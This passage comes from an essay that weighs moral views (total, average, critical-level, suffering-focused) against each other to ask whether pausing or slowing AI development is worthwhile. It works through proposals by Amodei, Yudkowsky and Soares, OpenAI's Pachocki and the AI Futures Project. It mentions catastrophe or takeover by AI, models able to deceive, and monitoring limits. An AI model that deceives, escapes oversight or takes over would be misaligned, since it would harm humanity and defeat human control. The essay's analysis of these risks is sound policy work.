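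If 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 30 years each, a ten-year delay raises that average by about half a year, a fifty-year delay by 2.3 years and a hundred-year delay by 4.9 years. The gain levels off only after thousands of years, because the average cannot rise above the length of a full modern life.

These verdicts are not very reassuring, because they depend on facts that seem irrelevant. If people in the distant past had lived much longer, the same pause in 2026 could make the world worse. Handfield also notes the familiar problem that, on an average view, adding one person with a terrible life can be better than adding many people with modestly good lives.

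On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. A life below the threshold makes the world worse, even if the person is glad to live it. The total view is the case where the threshold is zero. The table shows the value of postponing a catastrophe, with the threshold measured in good years per lifetime. It assumes about 7 billion births in fifty years and 14 billion in a hundred.

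| Threshold for a new life | 10-year delay | 50-year delay | 100-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | +86 | +460 | +980 |
| 30 years | +47 | +250 | +560 |
| 60 years | +7 | +40 | +140 |
| 80 years | −20 | −100 | −140 |

The figures are in billions of life-years. With a threshold of 30 years, every child born during a ten-year delay counts as a loss, but existing people gain so much that the delay is still clearly worthwhile. In a much longer delay, most people born during it live full lives of about 73 years. On a critical-level view, each further year of delay is then good if a full life is above the threshold and bad if it is below, however long the delay has already lasted.

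Fanciullo gives reasons to doubt such thresholds. The thresholds imply that a future in which everyone has a life just worth living is no better than extinction, and they can make adding a few miserable people better than adding many people whose lives are good but below the threshold.

### Views that give priority to suffering

A strict negative utilitarian counts suffering but not happiness. On this view, postponing a catastrophe is bad because people go on suffering in the added years, and longer delays are worse. If 5 percent of life-years are bad, a ten-year delay adds about 4.3 billion bad years and a hundred-year delay about 49 billion. The suffering caused by the catastrophe itself makes little difference, since it happens in either case, although a later catastrophe would probably kill more people.

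Most people who care especially about suffering are less extreme, and might give a bad year several times the weight of a good one. If 5 percent of years are bad, and each is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the delay is still worthwhile unless a bad year gets more than 19 times the weight of a good one. The case for delay is much weaker if the suffering of farmed animals is included, because humanity would keep farming them during the delay.

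A person might instead judge a world by the worst life in it. Handfield points out that new people cannot improve the worst life already lived, but one of them might have a worse one. This view therefore gives a reason against any delay in which people have children, however good most of the children's lives would be.

A more general difficulty with the strict view is that it recommends extinction as soon as possible, provided it is painless. Someone who accepted the view would oppose preventing the catastrophe as well as postponing it. AI could complicate this conclusion, because the systems that replaced humanity might suffer too. Postponing a takeover would then delay their suffering while prolonging ours.

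Handfield thinks that even people who value good lives will eventually have a reason to let humanity end. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun engulfs it in about five billion years. People might still want children to carry on their projects, even though those children would live in misery. In his notation, the new generation's p would be very negative, while s would still rise for its parents.

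He doesn't think ordinary disasters justify giving up in this way, because later generations might recover and flourish. If an AI catastrophe were certain, there would be no later generations to hope for. People deciding whether to postpone it would have to judge the added years by how good those years were likely to be.

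## How the moral view changes the case for buying time

Suppose developers could launch superintelligence today and a government could make them wait ten years. Whether the wait is worth it depends on what the launch would do and on whose lives count. The table below applies the earlier formulas to three cases: a launch that kills everyone whenever it happens, a 20 percent risk that stays the same during the wait, and a 20 percent risk that falls to 15 percent because of safety research. A 20 percent risk is high but not far-fetched. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton once put the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* in The Business Times.

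### One ten-year pause under five views

The rows for people alive now are measured in years of life per person. The other rows are measured in "today's years", each worth a year of life for the whole present population. People have 45 years left on average without life extension, and 1,400 if a launch succeeds and life extension follows. Apart from any life extension, a year after the launch is no better than a year before it.

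Ord's estimates imply that dangers other than AI add 0.07 percent a year to the risk. Either these dangers continue forever, or a successful launch ends them and brings a safe future worth a million of today's years. The numbers are illustrative.

| View | Catastrophe certain | Risk stays at 20% | Risk falls from 20% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, no life extension | +9.6 | +1.9 | +3.7 |
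| People alive now, with life extension | +9.6 | −80 | −16 |
| Everyone, discounted at 3% a year | +8.6 | +1.7 | +3.0 |
| Total view, danger never ends | +10 | +2 | +73 |
| Total view, success brings lasting safety | +10 | −5,600 | +44,000 |

If catastrophe is certain, pausing is better on every moral view, and by nearly the same amount. The prospect of life extension or lasting safety makes no difference, because no launch can lead to either.

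If a ten-year pause leaves the risk at 20 percent, it adds only two years to people's expected lifespan, because in four cases out of five they would have lived through those ten years anyway. The pause becomes a net loss when a successful launch would bring something that people can lose by waiting. If it would bring life extension, about 8 percent of people die before the launch, and each of them loses an expected 1,120 years. If it would bring lasting safety, there is a 0.7 percent chance that some other disaster destroys humanity first. An immediate launch has an expected value of 800,000 years, so the pause reduces that value by about 5,600 years.

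If the risk falls to 15 percent, the total view with lasting safety switches to favoring the pause. Five percentage points of a million years are worth 50,000 years, far more than is lost by waiting, and a fall to 19.4 percent would have been enough. For people hoping for life extension, the same five points are worth only about 64 years each, less than the 80 they lose. They would break even at about 14 percent, so lowering the risk by about one more percentage point would end the disagreement between the two views on this pause.

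Some of these results change sign under different assumptions. If success gave people 100 years instead of 1,400, they would gain from the pause in all three columns. The discounted row turns negative once life after the launch is 25 percent better than before with a constant risk, or about 50 percent better with the falling risk. If people alive now discount their own later years at 3 percent, the loss of 80 years shrinks to almost nothing and the loss of 16 becomes a gain of about one year.

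Whether AI can extend life or make humanity permanently safe is a question of fact. Two people who care only about the present generation can disagree about a pause because one expects more from medicine, while people with opposed moral views can agree about it because they expect the same from safety research. Such expectations can also lead people to agree or disagree about the proposals actually being made.

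### Amodei's slowdown of a year or two

In his September essay, Amodei proposes slowing AI development without halting it. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

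Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers have something to study, and he believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

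If Amodei is right, a delay is worthwhile on every view in the table. If the risk starts at 20 percent, a one-year delay has to cut it by about 0.6 percentage points to benefit people hoping for life extension, but by only about 0.06 points to be worthwhile on the total view with lasting safety. On the other views, a delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the risk. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so his case depends more on the research succeeding than it would if he expected little from AI medicine.

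His critics doubt that a year or two would achieve so much. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that he asserts without argument that careful work can make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. People with identical moral views could still disagree about this, because it is a question about research. Even if Lifland is right, a short delay can be worthwhile, since reducing the risk by 0.6 points requires far less than solving alignment.

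It is less clear that Amodei's measures would buy a year. In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If the company keeps it up, Lifland expects delays of about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. In his model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run adds only two or three days of delay, though he thinks that is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain.

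Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and plans to move over 100 more, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For anyone who hopes for life extension or lasting safety, the extra staff may matter more than the days gained.

Support for a slowdown in one country also depends on what its rivals do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy and learn from American models. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy and learn from, so the article concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without necessarily losing its lead. That seems plausible for a delay of months, but a two-year delay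 would be much riskier without an agreement, because it is longer than either estimate of the lead.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's open-ended ban

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents superintelligence as almost certain doom. Bostrom reports that they want a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition.

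Every view in the table supports the ban for as long as doom is certain. At lower risks, the views differ on how much the ban must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 90 percent today and the ban lasts fifty years. On the total view with lasting safety, the ban is worthwhile if the risk falls below 89.6 percent. For people hoping for life extension, the risk has to fall below about 83 percent, because more than half of them will have died during the ban. If the risk is only 20 percent today, a fifty-year ban is bad for them even if it removes the danger completely. So someone who cares only about the present generation and expects AI medicine to greatly extend lives could support the ban only if they think the risk is very high.

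A permanent ban is harder to justify on some of these views. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Someone who thinks people could get all the benefits of superintelligence in other ways should support the ban at any level of risk. But if only AI can bring lasting safety, humanity's expected future without it is about 1,400 years instead of a million. A permanent ban is then right only if the launch risk would always stay above 99.8 percent.

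Some opponents think any pause might be permanent. The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives most of AI's rapid progress and that a pause would probably frighten investors away. Progress would then depend only on the slow improvement of computer chips, and superintelligence might never arrive. On the total view with lasting safety, a 5 percent chance that it never arrives would cancel the entire benefit of the ten-year pause that cuts the risk to 15 percent.

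But a collapse in investment might only delay superintelligence. If the delay lasted fifty years, humanity would run about a 3.4 percent risk of some other disaster during that time, which is serious but tolerable for someone who looks millions of years ahead. People hoping to live for centuries would lose much more, since most of them would die before superintelligence arrived. The argument is therefore strongest for the present generation, and it depends on what investors would do, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

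### A short pause at a dangerous threshold

Bostrom advised developing AGI quickly and pausing briefly before deploying it. Recent proposals also include stopping at a threshold, but don't necessarily recommend haste beforehand. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits could rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

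A short pause can benefit people whom a long one would harm. Suppose one year of research on a nearly finished system cuts the risk from 20 to 15 percent, the same reduction as in the ten-year case. People hoping for life extension would then gain about 60 years each instead of losing 16. The one-year pause is also worthwhile under every other view in the table. Someone who expects no life extension would still prefer a ten-year pause to a one-year pause, and has no reason to hurry towards the threshold.

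This support depends on believing that research goes much faster once the dangerous system exists and that developers will stop in time. Westover (2026) disputes the second belief in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thought. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, while its developers held it back. Governments would also have little time to reach an agreement, and rivals have more reason to trust a company that is already slowing down than one that promises to stop later.

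The threshold might also be close. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows development. He argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during the final acceleration, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. On that forecast, pausing at the threshold differs little from pausing now. A longer forecast leaves more time for Bostrom's plan, though Westover's worry about the brakes remains.

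### The AI Futures Project's monthly risk cap

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, offers four ways for the US government to slow its own AI companies. The first is a temporary pause, during which the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A later rule could reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety work that companies would have to publish. Alternatively, the government could restrict companies to models at least nine months old for AI research.

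They would prefer to limit risk itself, for example to less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month, if assessors can make that work. A company could then advance whenever it had strong evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were only a tenth as efficient.

The cap limits each company's hazard rate, but someone who holds the total view and hopes for lasting safety cares about the sum of all companies' hazards until the danger ends. A single company that stayed at the limit for ten years would have a 70 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If four companies stayed there for one year, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 38 percent. For that person, the cap works only if the dangerous period is short or companies stay well below the limit.

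The limit also looks high for people alive now. Their ordinary risk of death is about 0.07 percent a month, and the limit would let one company add about fifteen times that. In the earlier example, even people hoping for 1,400 years of life would find one percentage point of risk as bad as a delay of about twenty months. If a company could avoid a month at the limit by waiting less than twenty months for better safeguards, they should want it to wait.

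The cap therefore suits people who expect great benefits from AI and believe that assessors can measure its dangers. The second belief is doubtful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues admit that such assessments are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. Westover, writing for the same organisation, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of causing serious harm is safe. Assessors under commercial pressure might approve dangerous work. He prefers rules that don't require such judgements, including limits on the compute companies use for AI research and a six-month delay before they use new models in that research. He would follow these rules with an attempt at an international ban.

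These rules are easier to check, but they could also hold back harmless work. That loss is small if AI's benefits are modest, but larger if many people are waiting for cures. A cap based on good measurements would be better on nearly every moral view, which is a reason to develop the measurements but not to rely on them yet.

### Weighing the views by expected value

Suppose a government is unsure which moral view is right. It gives 60 percent credence to caring only about people alive now, 15 percent to discounting everyone's future at 3 percent, and 25 percent to the total view. It also thinks AI has a 50 percent chance of extending life and a 10 percent chance of bringing lasting safety. It should use these same factual chances when calculating the pause's value under each moral view. If the pause cuts the risk from 20 to 15 percent, it is worth −6 years on the view that counts only people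 alive now, +3 on the discounting view and about +4,500 on the total view.

One method is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and choose the option with the highest expected value. This requires a common unit. If a year of life for the present population counts equally on every view, the pause is worth about 1,100 such years, almost all of it from the total view. The government would favour the pause even if it gave the total view only a one-in-700 chance of being right and put the rest of its credence in the view that only people alive now count.

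Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord show in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017) that, in general, as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value favours the options that are best on the total view and critical-level views, even if those views seem unlikely. On the total view, the stakes grow with every future person, whereas at most 8.3 billion people are at stake on a view that counts only people alive now.

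The total view can also weigh against caution. If the risk stays at 20 percent, the same government would reject the pause, valuing it at about −160 years. It would reject the pause even if it were certain that AI could not extend life. People alive now and the discounting view would then both favour waiting, but the total view would outweigh them because of the 10 percent chance of lasting safety.

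The main objection is that a government that gives three-quarters of its credence to other views ends up acting almost as if it were sure of the total view. The common unit is also questionable, because neither theory provides a way to compare a year of life on one view with a year on the other. One possible fix is to give every view the same distance between its best and worst options. But with only two options, this reduces the method to a vote weighted by credence, and the pause would lose by 60 to 40, however much was at stake on the views that favor it.

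### Bargaining in a moral parliament

The moral parliament, an idea Bostrom developed with Ord, is meant to avoid both results. In this thought experiment, each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates can bargain before they vote. In this example, 60 delegates represent people alive now, 15 the discounting view and 25 the total view.

In a simple vote, the delegates for people alive now would defeat the ten-year pause that cuts the risk to 15 percent. But they oppose it only mildly, since the 6 years these people would lose are about 1 percent of the life they could otherwise expect. The total-view delegates care a great deal about the pause, so they have a reason to offer something in exchange. They could accept a shorter pause, or exempt medical AI and pay for research on ageing. Even for people certain to get life extension after a successful launch, preventing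 about a sixth of the ordinary deaths during the ten years would offset their loss from the pause.

If the risk stays at 20 percent, 85 of the 100 delegates oppose the pause and there is little to bargain over. If catastrophe is certain, all 100 support it. The parliament differs from expected-value weighting mainly in the middle case, where it would probably approve a modified pause instead of imposing the original one on the majority.

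The main objection to the parliament is that its result depends on rules the method does not supply. Supporters of a pause have to offer concessions if development continues when the delegates fail to agree, while opponents have to offer them if a pause is already in force. Bostrom and Ord's model doesn't settle which starting point is fair, or whether closely related views should have separate delegates. The parliament still better describes what a democratic government should do when its citizens disagree, since no single view can take over merely because it implies larger stakes. For a person deciding alone, the choice between the methods is less clear, because ignoring enormous stakes can also be a serious mistake.

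### A delay that most views support

A one-year pause that cut the risk from 20 to 19 percent would have positive value in every row of the table, even if life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now. Someone using either expected-value weighting or a moral parliament would approve the pause. A strict negative utilitarian would not, nor would someone who thought that the only danger was an AI takeover and that a future run by AIs would be at least as good as a human one.

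The agreement depends on the pause ending. A 0.5 percent chance that it became permanent would cancel the benefit for people certain that AI could extend their lives. On the total view, if the safety gains last, a chance of a little over 1 percent would cancel it. If the year cut the risk further, to 15 percent, both groups could tolerate about a 5 percent chance that development never resumed. The pause should therefore have an end date that governments extend only if the research is working. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also warns against stopping AI development and then resuming in a worse position, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust.

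Allowing people to keep using existing AI would make agreement even easier. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause frontier research in the United States and China for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could support years of innovation in the meantime.

Preparing to pause requires even less agreement than pausing. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of AI companies have signed, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they support preparation that costs little even if the danger never appears. They want governments to get better at measuring automated AI research, and they want technology that lets rival countries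 verify an agreement.

Tools for measuring progress in safety are valuable on almost any moral view, because the views disagree most about a pause when nobody knows whether it would reduce the risk. A government with such tools could continue a pause while the risk was falling and end it when the research stalled.
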